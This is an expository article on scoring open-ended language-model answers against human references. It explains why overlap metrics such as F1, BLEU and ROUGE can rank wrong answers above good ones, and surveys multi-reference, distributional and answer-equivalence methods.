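# Scoring open-ended language-model answers against a single human reference: telling error from preference

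## What it means to grade an answer against one human answer

In reference-based evaluation of language models, an evaluator collects questions, has a person write an answer to each one, and scores the model's answers by how closely they resemble the human answers. The method came from research on machine translation and automatic summarization, where a professional's translation or summary was a natural standard for comparison, and it spread to question answering, dialogue and general-purpose assistants. It is attractive because a program can compare the answers at almost no cost and with the same result every time.

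Comparing a model's answer with a single human answer is easy when the question is "What is the capital of Wisconsin?" But when the question asks for advice, an explanation or an opinion, two good answers may share hardly any words. The evaluator then can't tell from a low score whether the model wrote nonsense, ignored half the question, or gave a good answer that differs from the one this person wrote.

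The *prompt* is the text that the model responds to. The *reference* is the human-written answer, and the *candidate* is the model's answer being graded. The *acceptable set* contains every answer that a competent person would accept for that prompt. Nobody lists the whole set, and for most open-ended prompts it would be impossible. The reference is usually in the set, and the variation among people's answers to the same prompt gives some idea of how many other answers the set contains. An *error* is a fault that puts a candidate outside the acceptable set. A *preference* is a choice between answers that are all in the set. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers, with or without access to the reference.

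Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* that one reference, or even a handful, cannot cover all the possible outputs in open-ended tasks. The machine-learning writer Raschka treats the reference as a useful example of a good response, but rarely the only one.

### Three questions behind one score

Suppose a candidate gets 0.4 against the reference. People read such a number as an answer to at least three different questions:

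- Does the candidate say the same thing as the reference?
- Is the candidate acceptable?
- Is the candidate better or worse than some other answer?

Whether two answers are the same depends on the two texts and the question they both answer. In a method called answer matching, a judge checks only this. Whether a candidate answer is acceptable depends on the candidate and the prompt, and the reference is only evidence of whether it is acceptable. Calling one answer better or worse than another requires a standard for comparing them, and sensible people can disagree about the standard.

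If the reference is acceptable and the candidate says the same thing, the candidate's content is also acceptable, though its grammar may not be. A candidate that says something else may be wrong, acceptable, or better than the reference. Marking candidates down for differing from the reference therefore relies on the false assumption that every acceptable answer says the same thing.

People who design human evaluations already make similar distinctions. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for recording how such a study was run. Researchers state on it whether graders assessed each output in its own right, relative to the input, or relative to something outside the system. The form also separates correctness from what it calls goodness. For goodness, no general procedure can establish that an output is as good as possible, and graders can only say which of two outputs is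 better.

### How the usual metrics work

**Exact match** scores an answer 1 if it is the same string as the reference and 0 otherwise, usually after light cleaning. *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia articles, ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match suits names, dates and labels but fails on full sentences, because "The capital is Madison" does not match "Madison".

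**Word-level F1** gives partial credit. Let $m$ be the number of words that the two answers share, counting repeats, and let $c$ and $r$ be the lengths of the candidate and the reference. Precision is $P = m/c$, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is $R = m/r$, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

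F1 ignores word order because it treats each answer as a bag of words. Even people do not get full marks on these measures. When the SQuAD team graded one person's answers against other people's answers to the same questions, the person scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches were over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair gets 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1, even though neither answer is wrong.

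**BLEU** dates from 2001, when researchers at IBM built it for machine translation. It uses n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, one computes the share $p_n$ of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with a cap so that a candidate gains nothing by repeating "the" seven times. The score is

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference, in which case it falls to $e^{1-r/c}$. IBM's researchers meant BLEU for whole test sets, ideally with several references per sentence. On a single short answer it is harsh: if no run of four words matches, the product is zero, unless the evaluator adds a smoothing correction.

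**ROUGE** followed in 2004 as a way to score summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Evaluators often report these as F-scores, which makes ROUGE-1 nearly the same as word-level F1.

The metrics so far are all *overlap metrics*, scores computed from the words or word sequences that the two texts share. **Embedding similarity** instead uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is near 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a variant in which every word gets its own vector, which depends on the rest of the sentence. Each word is matched with the most similar word in the other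 text, and the similarities are averaged.

None of the five takes the prompt as an input. Lan and colleagues' tables of evaluation methods list BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore as needing a reference but not the context.

### Five answers about a restaurant

A user asks, "My sister is vegetarian and lands at six. Where should I take her to eat?" The human reference is "Take her to the Indian place near the station." We assume that the Indian place has plenty of vegetarian dishes and that the other restaurants below exist and are open. For the five candidates below, we count every word and ignore capital letters.

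| Candidate | Type | Words shared with the reference | F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the station to the Indian place near her | nonsensical | 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Take her to the steak place near the station | context-blind | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Take she to Indian place near station | ungrammatical | 6 of 7 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The Indian restaurant by the station would be good | equivalent | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
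| Try Luigi's on Mill Street, which has good vegetable lasagne | differently preferred | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reference has nine words, counting "the" twice. The nonsensical candidate uses exactly those nine words, so its F1 is 18/18. The context-blind candidate changes one word and gets 16/18, though its well-formed answer is wrong for a vegetarian. The ungrammatical candidate shares six of its seven words with the reference and gets 12/16. The equivalent answer shares only "the" (twice), "Indian" and "station", so it gets 8/18. The Luigi's answer shares no words and gets 0. Exact match would give all five zero.

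F1 ranks these answers in nearly the reverse of the order a reader would choose. A reader would put the last two on top, in either order, and then the ungrammatical answer, whose meaning is clear enough. The steak place and the gibberish would go at the bottom, though it's debatable which is worse, since the sister might go to the steak place.

The counting convention matters a little. With articles dropped, as in SQuAD, the scores are 1.00, 0.86, 0.86, 0.29 and 0. The ungrammatical answer now ties with the steak-place answer because its missing articles no longer lower its score. The two good answers still score lowest.

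This happens mostly because a very small edit can make an answer badly wrong, while a good alternative usually replaces most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) describes this asymmetry for negation, where reversing a statement inserts or swaps a word and keeps the rest, but restating it faithfully means choosing new words. "Don't take her to the Indian place near the station" would get an F1 of 0.95.

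F1 also gives every word equal weight. "Indian" carries most of the information in the reference, but replacing it with "steak" lowers the score exactly as much as replacing one "the". "Steak" is a mistake because the prompt includes the word "vegetarian", but F1 is calculated without the prompt.

The zero for Luigi's, by contrast, resulted from who happened to write the reference. If that person had written "Try Luigi's, they do a good vegetable lasagne", the same candidate would have scored 0.56.

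The example is contrived, but the same pattern occurs in ordinary sentences. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars".

### Which metrics register the scrambled order

F1 and ROUGE-1 cannot detect scrambled word order, since any reordering of the same words gets the same score. BLEU partly can. The scrambled answer keeps all nine single words but only five of eight word pairs, three of seven triples and two of six runs of four, so its BLEU score falls to 0.55. Its ROUGE-L score falls to 0.67, because "take … to the Indian place near" stays in order and the other three words do not. Both metrics now rank the scrambled answer below the steak place, so sensitivity to word order fixes one of the five scores. The larger problem remains, because both metrics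 still rank the scrambled answer above the two answers a reader would want. BLEU also lowers the ungrammatical answer and the equivalent answer to zero, the same score as Luigi's.

Whether an embedding score registers word order depends on how the system builds the vector. If it averages one fixed vector per word, any shuffling of the same words produces an identical result, as *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) notes, and the scrambled answer would again score a perfect 1. BERTScore's vectors do change with the surrounding words, and Zhang and colleagues found it more robust than other metrics on PAWS, a test set of adversarial paraphrase pairs. The case is less certain for systems that compress a whole sentence into one vector. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists reversed negation, as well as swapped subjects and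 objects, among the near misses that a cosine threshold should reject, and treats such thresholds as brittle. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), this kind of similarity mainly reflects topic, and the steak answer is on topic.

Embedding scores can also easily be mistaken for close agreement, because even unrelated texts score well above zero. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) graded five small models on 11,528 questions from the forum r/AskReddit, using the replies posted there as references. Raw BERTScores ranged from 85.3% to 86.6%. When they paired each question with a model's answer to a different question, the score was only one to three points lower.

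Plain cosine similarity separated real pairings from random ones much better, by about two standard deviations, yet it gave all five models nearly the same score. A score can thus be good evidence that an answer is on topic while being almost useless for judging which model answers better. The problem remained despite the extra references (these questions had a median of 14 human replies each).

### What the older metrics still do

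Overlap metrics are still widely used. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them. Among papers only on translation, 87.4% used BLEU. Language-model judges have spread quickly, appearing in 46% of the papers from 2025, compared with 43% for human evaluation. But researchers mostly use newer measures alongside the old ones. Yang and colleagues call this metric inertia and attribute it partly to datasets with a single reference, for which an overlap score is the easiest measure to compute.

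Commercial tools offer the same metrics. OpenAI's developer guide to graders describes its text-similarity grader, which can use BLEU or ROUGE, as "useful for open-ended text responses". Microsoft's documentation page *Textual similarity evaluators* gives ROUGE a default pass mark of 0.5. At that mark, the three faulty restaurant answers pass and the two good ones fail, whether scored by ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L.

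Researchers have used lower pass marks. *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (2026) counts an open-ended reply as correct if its ROUGE-1 score against the best-matching human reference reaches 0.27, though it acknowledges that overlap may not reflect meaning or the quality of an argument. Work on detecting false statements by models has often used 0.3 on ROUGE-L. With either pass mark, the equivalent restaurant answer would pass, but so would the three faulty ones, and Luigi's would still fail. No pass mark can accept the good answers and reject the bad ones, because the good answers score lower.

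In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people checked 200 answers to questions that users had typed into Google. Agreement with their verdicts was 0.142 for ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, and 0.723 for a language-model judge. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the gap would probably be narrower on an ordinary sample.

However, *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that BLEU, computed against high-quality references, agrees with human preferences on general instruction-following data about as well as strong reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answer people will prefer. Models trained with BLEU as the reward were also competitive with models trained on such networks. The restaurant table makes this result look odder than it is. Answers to general instructions tend to be longer than nine words, so an overlap score has more words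 to compare, and current models hardly ever write answers like the one in the top row, "Take the station to the Indian place near her". Answers like those in the bottom two rows are not rare, and overlap scores misjudge them when they are short.

Overlap also works well for narrower tasks than grading, such as matching items. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists of names, dates and titles, uses ROUGE-1 only to match items in the model's list to items in the reference list. In a manual check, 3,303 of 3,313 pairings were correct. A judge then decides whether each item is right.

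## How much people's answers to the same prompt differ

The Luigi's answer scored zero only because of who happened to write the reference, so it makes sense to treat the reference as one draw from a distribution. People would write a range of answers to each prompt, some common and some rare, and the evaluator sees one of them. *Production variability* is how much these answers differ. It is separate from disagreement among raters, who may label the same answer differently.

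Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, trace production variability to differences in what people decide to say and in how they word it. Asked "How is your day?", one person answers "Fantastic, thank you!" and another replies "I asked you first", so their answers differ in content. A translator has almost no choice of content, because the source sentence settles it, but can still word the translation in many ways. Both kinds of variation also occur within one person. For example, an expert who simplifies the same sentence twice may produce two different texts.

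A judge that recognizes paraphrases can handle differences in wording, but it can't match Luigi's to the Indian place, because they are different restaurants. To give Luigi's credit, the evaluator needs more references or a grading method that doesn't depend on a match.

### Measuring the spread

Nobody can write out the whole distribution of human answers, so Giulianelli and colleagues work with samples from it. They take two answers to the same prompt and measure how far apart they are, from 0 to 1, in three ways:

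- **Lexical distance** is the number of n-grams that do not match, divided by the total number of n-grams in both texts.
- **Syntactic distance** is the same calculation on part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) instead of words. "The cat slept" and "The dog barked" have a syntactic distance of 0.
- **Semantic distance** is one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings.

The comparison uses three pairings of answers. Comparing human answers with each other shows how much people vary, and comparing repeated samples from one model shows how much the model varies. Comparing the model's answers with human answers shows how far apart they are. If the model writes as people do, all three distances should be similar. In ordinary reference-based scoring, closer is always better. Here, a model's answer should be about as far from a person's answer as another person's would be, so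 it can be too close as well as too far.

The study covers four tasks, each with at least five human answers per prompt. The last column compares the average distance between two model answers, sampled directly from the model's probabilities, with the average distance between two human answers.

| Task | Human answers | Model | Model's spread compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 500 sentences, 10 translators | OpusMT | lower: 0.25 lexical, 0.15 syntactic, 0.13 semantic |
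| Sentence simplification | 2,000 sentences, 10 crowd workers | Flan-T5 | slightly lower: 0.04, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Stories | 759 Reddit prompts, 5 to 92 stories each | GPT-2 | 0.07 higher in syntax, otherwise about equal |
| Dialogue | 1,028 conversations, 5 replies | DialoGPT | higher: 0.06 lexical, 0.04 syntactic |

People's answers differ most in dialogue, whether measured by words, syntax or meaning. Many pairs of replies have no words in common, though some of these still mean similar things. Translations and simplifications vary little. Stories vary about as much as dialogue in words and meaning, but their syntax varies about as little as that of translations.

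Some of this difference comes from how the datasets were collected. Two or three annotators wrote the five dialogue replies for each conversation, so they could deliberately vary their own replies, and their instructions ruled out short generic ones such as "Sure". The story writers on Reddit could read one another's stories before writing their own. Dialogue is very likely more open than translation, but the size of the gap depends partly on these instructions.

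The translation model's low spread is visible in single sentences. Ten people translated "reacted cautiously" in six different ways, but all ten of the model's samples contained *vorsichtig reagiert*. The dialogue model's replies varied too much, and in one example the extra variety consisted of bad answers. When a speaker mentioned a business call they needed to take, the human replies were all brief assent, while one of the model's was "You don't need a business call. You need a friend."

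Two groups of people don't match perfectly either. Giulianelli and colleagues split the human answers into separate groups and measured the gap between the groups' distances using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of numbers must shift to become the other. For word choice in translation, the gap was 0.04 between groups of people and 0.25 between the model and people. For the meaning of stories, it was 0.05 between groups of people and 0.10 between GPT-2 and people, so GPT-2 came fairly close. Giulianelli and colleagues acknowledge that a model could match the human spread perfectly without producing one acceptable answer.

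### Newer models vary less than people

All four of those models are old and small by current standards. The closest study to a replication on stories is *The Geometry of Creative Variability* by Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), who took 500 prompts with ten human stories each and had four models write 100,000 more. They computed the same kinds of distance for every prompt and scored from 0 to 1 how well each model's pattern across prompts matched the human one. The best score was 0.434, from the small model Gemma-2B, and instruction-tuned models did not score significantly better than the others. The score doesn't show whether a model varied too much or too little. The earlier study's tables show slightly too much variety in GPT-2's stories, with nearly all of the excess in syntax, although Garces Arias and colleagues describe that study as having found too little.

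Broader comparisons suggest that current models vary too little. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 23 open-weight models to 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, and compared them with about three human answers per prompt. The average cosine similarity was:

- 0.857 between two answers from the same model
- 0.750 between answers from two different models
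- 0.657 between answers from two different people

The fairest comparison is between answers from different models and answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. They were also about four times as long as people's, which could have inflated the similarity. Davey and colleagues checked this for answers from the same model by cutting every answer to 500 characters and counting shared four-character sequences. Two answers from one model still shared about twice as many sequences as two people's answers.

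*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and resemble one another. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier study had no human answers to compare with. Its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs passed the earlier study's threshold of 0.8. The earlier study's own same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

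Davey and colleagues provide the missing human baseline. Using the same embedding model, they found a similarity of 0.657 between people's answers, which is lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 between model answers with different ideas. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models share some style as well as ideas. Style probably doesn't fully explain why models' answers are alike. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to creativity tests were more alike than people's even after they controlled for how the answers were structured.

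Narrower studies have similar findings. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares news writing by people and by two generations of models. It finds that the newer, instruction-tuned models use a narrower range of grammar, and especially of vocabulary, than either people or the older base models. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) finds that three pretrained models do poorly at reproducing how people vary in choosing the next word of a text.

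High variety is not always a good sign, though. Of the 253 pairs of models that Davey and colleagues compared, only eight were less alike than people were. All eight included one of two very small models, whose output in languages other than English broke down into incoherent text. A model that always gives the same good answer is always right, so low variety is not an error, but it does affect the score. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 85% of the answers that used a single metaphor for time compared it to a river, so nearly every model would match a human reference that used "river" and fail against one that used "thief".

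### The ceiling that one reference imposes

Suppose people give four acceptable answers to some prompt: 40% of them say A, 30% say B, 20% say C and 10% say D. Assume also that the judge recognizes every paraphrase, so wording doesn't matter. The evaluator takes one person's answer as the reference and grades another person against it. They match if both say A, both say B, and so on. With $p_i$ as the share of people who give answer $i$, the chance of a match is

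$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30$$

So a person who always answers acceptably gets 30%. The other 70% are all *false negatives*, acceptable answers that the evaluator marks wrong.

If an answerer gives answer $i$ with probability $q_i$, its expected score is $\sum_i q_i p_i$. This is a weighted average of the shares $p_i$, so it can't exceed the largest share, 40%, which an answerer gets by always saying A. That is ten points more than an answerer would get by giving each answer as often as people do, although neither ever makes an error. A score of 40% here therefore doesn't mean that the answerer was wrong more often than right.

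The ceiling drops further if the evaluator compares strings instead of meanings. If each of the four answers has four equally common wordings, two people write the same string only 7.5% of the time. A perfect judge of meaning would bring measured agreement back to 30%. The remaining disagreement comes from people choosing different answers.

Now let the evaluator collect $k$ references from different people and give credit for matching any of them. Answer $i$ fails only if none of the $k$ writers gave it, which has probability $(1-p_i)^k$. A human-like answerer therefore scores

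$$\sum_i p_i\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

| References | Human-like answerer | Always says A | Always says D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% | 19% |
| 3 | 64% | 78% | 27% |
| 5 | 79% | 92% | 41% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% | 65% |

Using five references instead of one raises the human-like answerer's score from 30% to 79%. Further references help less, because most repeat an answer the evaluator already has. Rare answers still do badly. Even with five references, answer D fails 59% of the time, though it is as acceptable as answer A.

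A prompt such as "Write a metaphor about time" may have hundreds of possible answers rather than four. If 100 answers are equally common, a human-like answerer has a 1% chance of matching a single reference and a 4.9% chance of matching at least one of five. Reaching a 50% chance takes 69 references. Extra references therefore help most with prompts that have a handful of acceptable answers and very little with the most open ones.

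Averaging the scores against all the references, instead of taking the best score, makes the result less noisy but leaves the expected score at 30% however many references there are.

### The ceiling in real datasets

The arithmetic of the metrics only partly explains why people score low against one another. *References Matter* (2025) graded human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same documents and found average ROUGE-L scores between 25 and 29 out of 100 on three datasets. For news articles with eleven human summaries each, the ROUGE-1 gap between an article's best- and worst-scoring human summaries averaged about 35 points, while the gap between the best and worst systems' summaries was under 20. Changing the reference can therefore affect scores more than changing the system, and rankings of systems by BLEU or ROUGE often changed with the choice of reference.

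In dialogue, human replies can score lower than machine replies when there is only one reference. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, scored human replies and four dialogue systems of the time with BLEU-2, which counts the single words and word pairs a reply shares with the reference. With one reference, people scored 0.051 and three of the four systems beat them, the best with 0.066. With four more human replies per conversation as references, people scored 0.164 and the best system 0.106.

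The reversal fits the arithmetic, since bland, predictable replies do relatively well against a single reference. However, the same crowd worker wrote all four added replies to each conversation, and the human reply being tested was one of those four. Some of the human replies' lead may therefore reflect one writer's habits.

In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a diner asks for the check, and the system answers, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you." Human raters gave this reply full marks, but it scored 0.03 against the original reference, "ok, how was everything?" The score rose to 0.33 when more references were added, including "i'll be right back with it".

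### Where extra references stop helping

More references also made the scores agree better with human ratings. For BLEU-2, Gupta and colleagues found that the rank correlation with raters' judgments of single replies rose from 0.03 with one reference to 0.21 with five. Agreement improved steeply up to three to five references and levelled off at around eight. Zouhar and Bojar (2024) studied translation in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* and found gains up to about seven references per sentence, with negligible gains after that.

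The levelling-off shows that more references no longer help this metric, not that eight references cover every acceptable reply. The correlation is still weak at 0.21, and a metric that counts shared words will misjudge many replies however many references it has.

A larger dataset shows the same limit. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) introduced DailyDialog++ in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. It adds five human replies to each of 19,071 conversations, and Giulianelli and colleagues took their dialogue data from it. Sai and colleagues tested whether metrics could tell a relevant reply from one taken at random from another conversation, where guessing gets 50%. BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, got 61% with one reference and 69% to 70% with four. BERTScore rose from 64% to 69%. A model that Sai and colleagues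 trained to read the conversation, without any reference, got 88%. Telling relevant replies from random ones is an easy test, so 70% is a poor result, and reading the conversation helped far more than adding three references.

Extra references may help even less with current models. *References Matter* found that extra references improved agreement with human ratings for summarization systems from 2017 to 2019. For summaries by four newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, they had no effect or made agreement slightly worse. Raters scored those summaries about as highly as the human ones. When candidates are as good as the references, closeness to a reference is probably a poor measure of quality. The test on newer models used only 48 documents, so it is weaker evidence than the test on older systems.

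Cost also limits how many references evaluators can collect, so it makes sense to spend more on prompts with many plausible replies. Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting more references for "What did you do yesterday?" than for "Would you like to dance?", which has fewer plausible replies. Evaluators can also generate references automatically. *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) cites work by Gangal and colleagues in which automatically expanded sets of dialogue replies improved agreement with human ratings. A language-model grader can compare the candidate answer with each reference and decide by vote.

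### Building alternative answers automatically

When answers are only a word or two long, a program can try to list the alternatives. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021) did this in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* for GQA, a set of questions about images that accepts only one answer to each. For "Who is holding the bat?", GQA accepts "batter" but not "batsman" or "hitter".

Their method first collects candidate alternatives for each accepted answer from two databases of related words and two kinds of word embedding. Some candidates are wrong, such as "man" as an alternative to "woman", which came from one of these sources. To filter these out, the program takes 50 sentences containing the original answer and swaps in the alternative. A model trained to recognize entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) then scores each pair of sentences. The program drops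 any alternative with an average score below 0.5 and keeps at most the six best. Going beyond six added little to the scores, and by nine the lists contained noise.

With these *alternative answer sets*, the score of the image-question model LXMERT rose from 60.06 to 64.55. On another dataset, which already accepted several answers per question, it rose by only 0.82 points. Luo and colleagues also had three people check the lists, and the automatic and human-checked sets overlapped by 80.5%. The checkers could only remove items, so the overlap means they kept about four in five. It doesn't measure how many acceptable answers the lists lacked.

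Another weakness is that the program makes a list for each answer, not for each question, so "women" gets "people" as an alternative whatever the question was. That may be fine for "Who is wearing the dress?", but it would be wrong for a question about whether the people in the picture are men or women. The method also deals mostly with wording. In a manual check of 600 GQA questions, Luo and colleagues found that 5.8% referred to an object when the image contained several of that kind, so people could reasonably answer about different ones. A list of synonyms for one person's answer will not include what someone else would say about another object.

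### Comparing whole distributions

If the reference is only one draw from a distribution, an evaluator could compare the distributions of human and model answers instead of matching single answers. *MAUVE* (2021) introduced a widely used way of doing this. The evaluator embeds a large batch of human texts and a large batch of model texts, then sorts them all into clusters. The share of human texts in each cluster gives a distribution $P$, and the share of model texts gives $Q$.

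The program then mixes the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$, and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far $P$ and $Q$ each lie from the mixture. One distance is large when the model writes texts that people hardly ever write, and the other when it never writes texts that people often do. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the pair of distances traces a curve, and the area under it, after rescaling, is the MAUVE score. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that $P$ and $Q$ are more alike.

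Comparing a batch of model answers with a batch of human answers, as MAUVE does, avoids the single-reference ceiling because the model doesn't have to match any particular person. In the four-answer example, a model that always said A would lose points for never saying B, C or D, whereas matching against references rewards that model. However, the evaluator often needs more than a thousand texts for a stable score, and the score applies only to the whole batch, not to any one answer. If the batches contain only the answers, without their prompts, shuffling a model's answers so that each is paired with the wrong prompt wouldn't change the MAUVE score.

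## The same answer in other words

To grade an answer by its meaning rather than its wording, an evaluator needs a definition of when two answers mean the same thing.

Two answers are *equivalent* if they mean the same thing in the context of the question. The question matters because people leave out of an answer what it has already supplied. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "What types of teachers are retiring the most?" Here "secondary school" is equivalent to "secondary school teachers", although the two phrases mean different things on their own. Occasionally the source text matters too. If the question is who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future, "Queen Bees" is equivalent to "women", but only to someone who knows from the passage that Tesla meant it as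 a metaphor.

Bulian and colleagues found the same faults in F1 that the restaurant table shows. F1 gives "50–140 cm" a score of 0 against "0.5–1.4 m", even though the ranges are identical. It gives "P is not equal to NP" more than 0.8 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim.

Requiring exactly the same meaning would be too strict for grading, because a candidate can improve on the reference. In one of Bulian and colleagues' examples, the question is why Warsaw has so many plant species. The reference is just "location", while the candidate explains that the city lies where several large floral regions meet. Bulian and colleagues therefore use a one-way rule. A candidate can replace the reference if

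- it contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains, and
- it adds nothing misleading and not too much that is superfluous.

They had raters apply this rule to 17,655 pairs of answers to SQuAD questions, each pairing a reference with a model's answer that didn't match it exactly. The raters judged 55% equivalent. When several people rated the same pair, they all agreed more than 88% of the time. People can evidently apply the rule consistently, at least to short answers when they can see the source passage.

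### Hard cases

Whether "1524" is equivalent to "the 16th century" depends on the question. If the question is "In which century did the town burn down?", either answer will do. If it is "In what year did the town burn down?", "the 16th century" doesn't give the year. "When did the town burn down?" doesn't specify how precise the answer must be. In that case, under the one-way rule, "1524" can replace "the 16th century", but not the reverse.

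A correct answer can also be more or less specific than the reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, instruct their grading model to accept "Labrador" where the reference is "dog", because the more specific answer covers everything in the reference, but to reject "dog" where the reference is "Labrador". Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, instead propose giving bonus or partial marks, depending on how large an inference separates the answer from the reference.

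A grader that accepts answers more specific than the reference may accept wrong ones, because the reference can't be used to check the extra detail. If the reference answer is "the 16th century" and the town burned down in 1561, the grader would accept "1524" because it falls in the right century.

Graders disagree more about a correct answer with a false claim attached. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Wisconsin?", the reference is "Madison", and the candidate is "Madison, which is also the state's largest city" (Milwaukee is larger). Bulian and colleagues' rule rejects this as misleading. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), which sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, also counts an answer with an added false claim as incorrect. Chandak and colleagues only require the candidate to cover the reference and tell the grading model not to assess correctness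 beyond that, so this candidate passes.

Someone testing whether a model knows state capitals can ignore the remark about size, but someone measuring how often a model misinforms people has to count it. Scores from the two policies are not comparable.

Finally, a candidate may give one item when the question requires a list. "France" is a true but incomplete answer to "Which countries border Switzerland?", and it fails under all three sets of instructions. "France" is a correct answer to "Name a country that borders Switzerland", but it is not equivalent to the reference if the reference is "Italy".

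### What exact match missed in 2023

Recognizing equivalent answers became a practical problem for question answering when language models began to reply in full sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) took 301 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two people judged every answer using a search engine, and a third settled their 202 disagreements.

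| System | Exact match | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, given only the question | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, given 64 example answers first | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| EMDR², which looks up Wikipedia passages | 53.2% | 73.1% |
| DPR, which also looks up passages | 45.9% | 58.8% |

EMDR² came first by exact match, while InstructGPT with examples came first by human judgment. Across all 12 systems, the two rankings were only weakly correlated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.23 (1 means identical rankings, and around 0 means unrelated ones).

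The two InstructGPT rows suggest that exact match was largely measuring format. Seeing 64 examples raised the model's exact-match score by 21 points but its score from human judges by only 4. The examples presumably taught it how short an answer should be.

Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected:

- 50.3% had the same meaning as the reference. Some used other words, and some put the reference inside a sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995".
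- 20.6% answered questions that ask for a list or an example. One such question asks for a government monopoly in the United States, and the references did not include the Postal Service.
- 15.0% were more or less detailed than the reference, such as "1960" against "July 4, 1960".
- Most of the rest came from ambiguous questions or wrong references.

So about half of these false negatives were not simply a matter of wording. The annotators could accept the Postal Service because they judged each answer against the question, without knowing which was the reference. The 71.4% is the share of InstructGPT's answers that were acceptable, and a perfect judge of equivalence to the reference would have given a lower figure.

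The study also tested three automatic graders. One was BEM, a classifier that Bulian and colleagues built by training the small language model BERT on their human ratings. The others were InstructGPT and GPT-4, each prompted with the question, the reference and the candidate. Of the 493 acceptable answers, BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. The graders accepted most of the answers that differed in wording or level of detail, but did worse on list questions. The graders' rankings were much closer to the human one, with a τ of 0.70 for BEM and 0.75 for InstructGPT.

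However, the graders also accepted answers with invented details. Without examples to imitate, InstructGPT tended to write long answers with extra information. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, it gave a detailed account of Jack Nicholson's win, which was in 1976. People rejected 86 of its answers, and 47 of those contained claims that Kamalloo and colleagues could not trace to any source. As a grader, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. So both InstructGPT and BEM ranked InstructGPT higher without examples than with them, the reverse of the human ranking.

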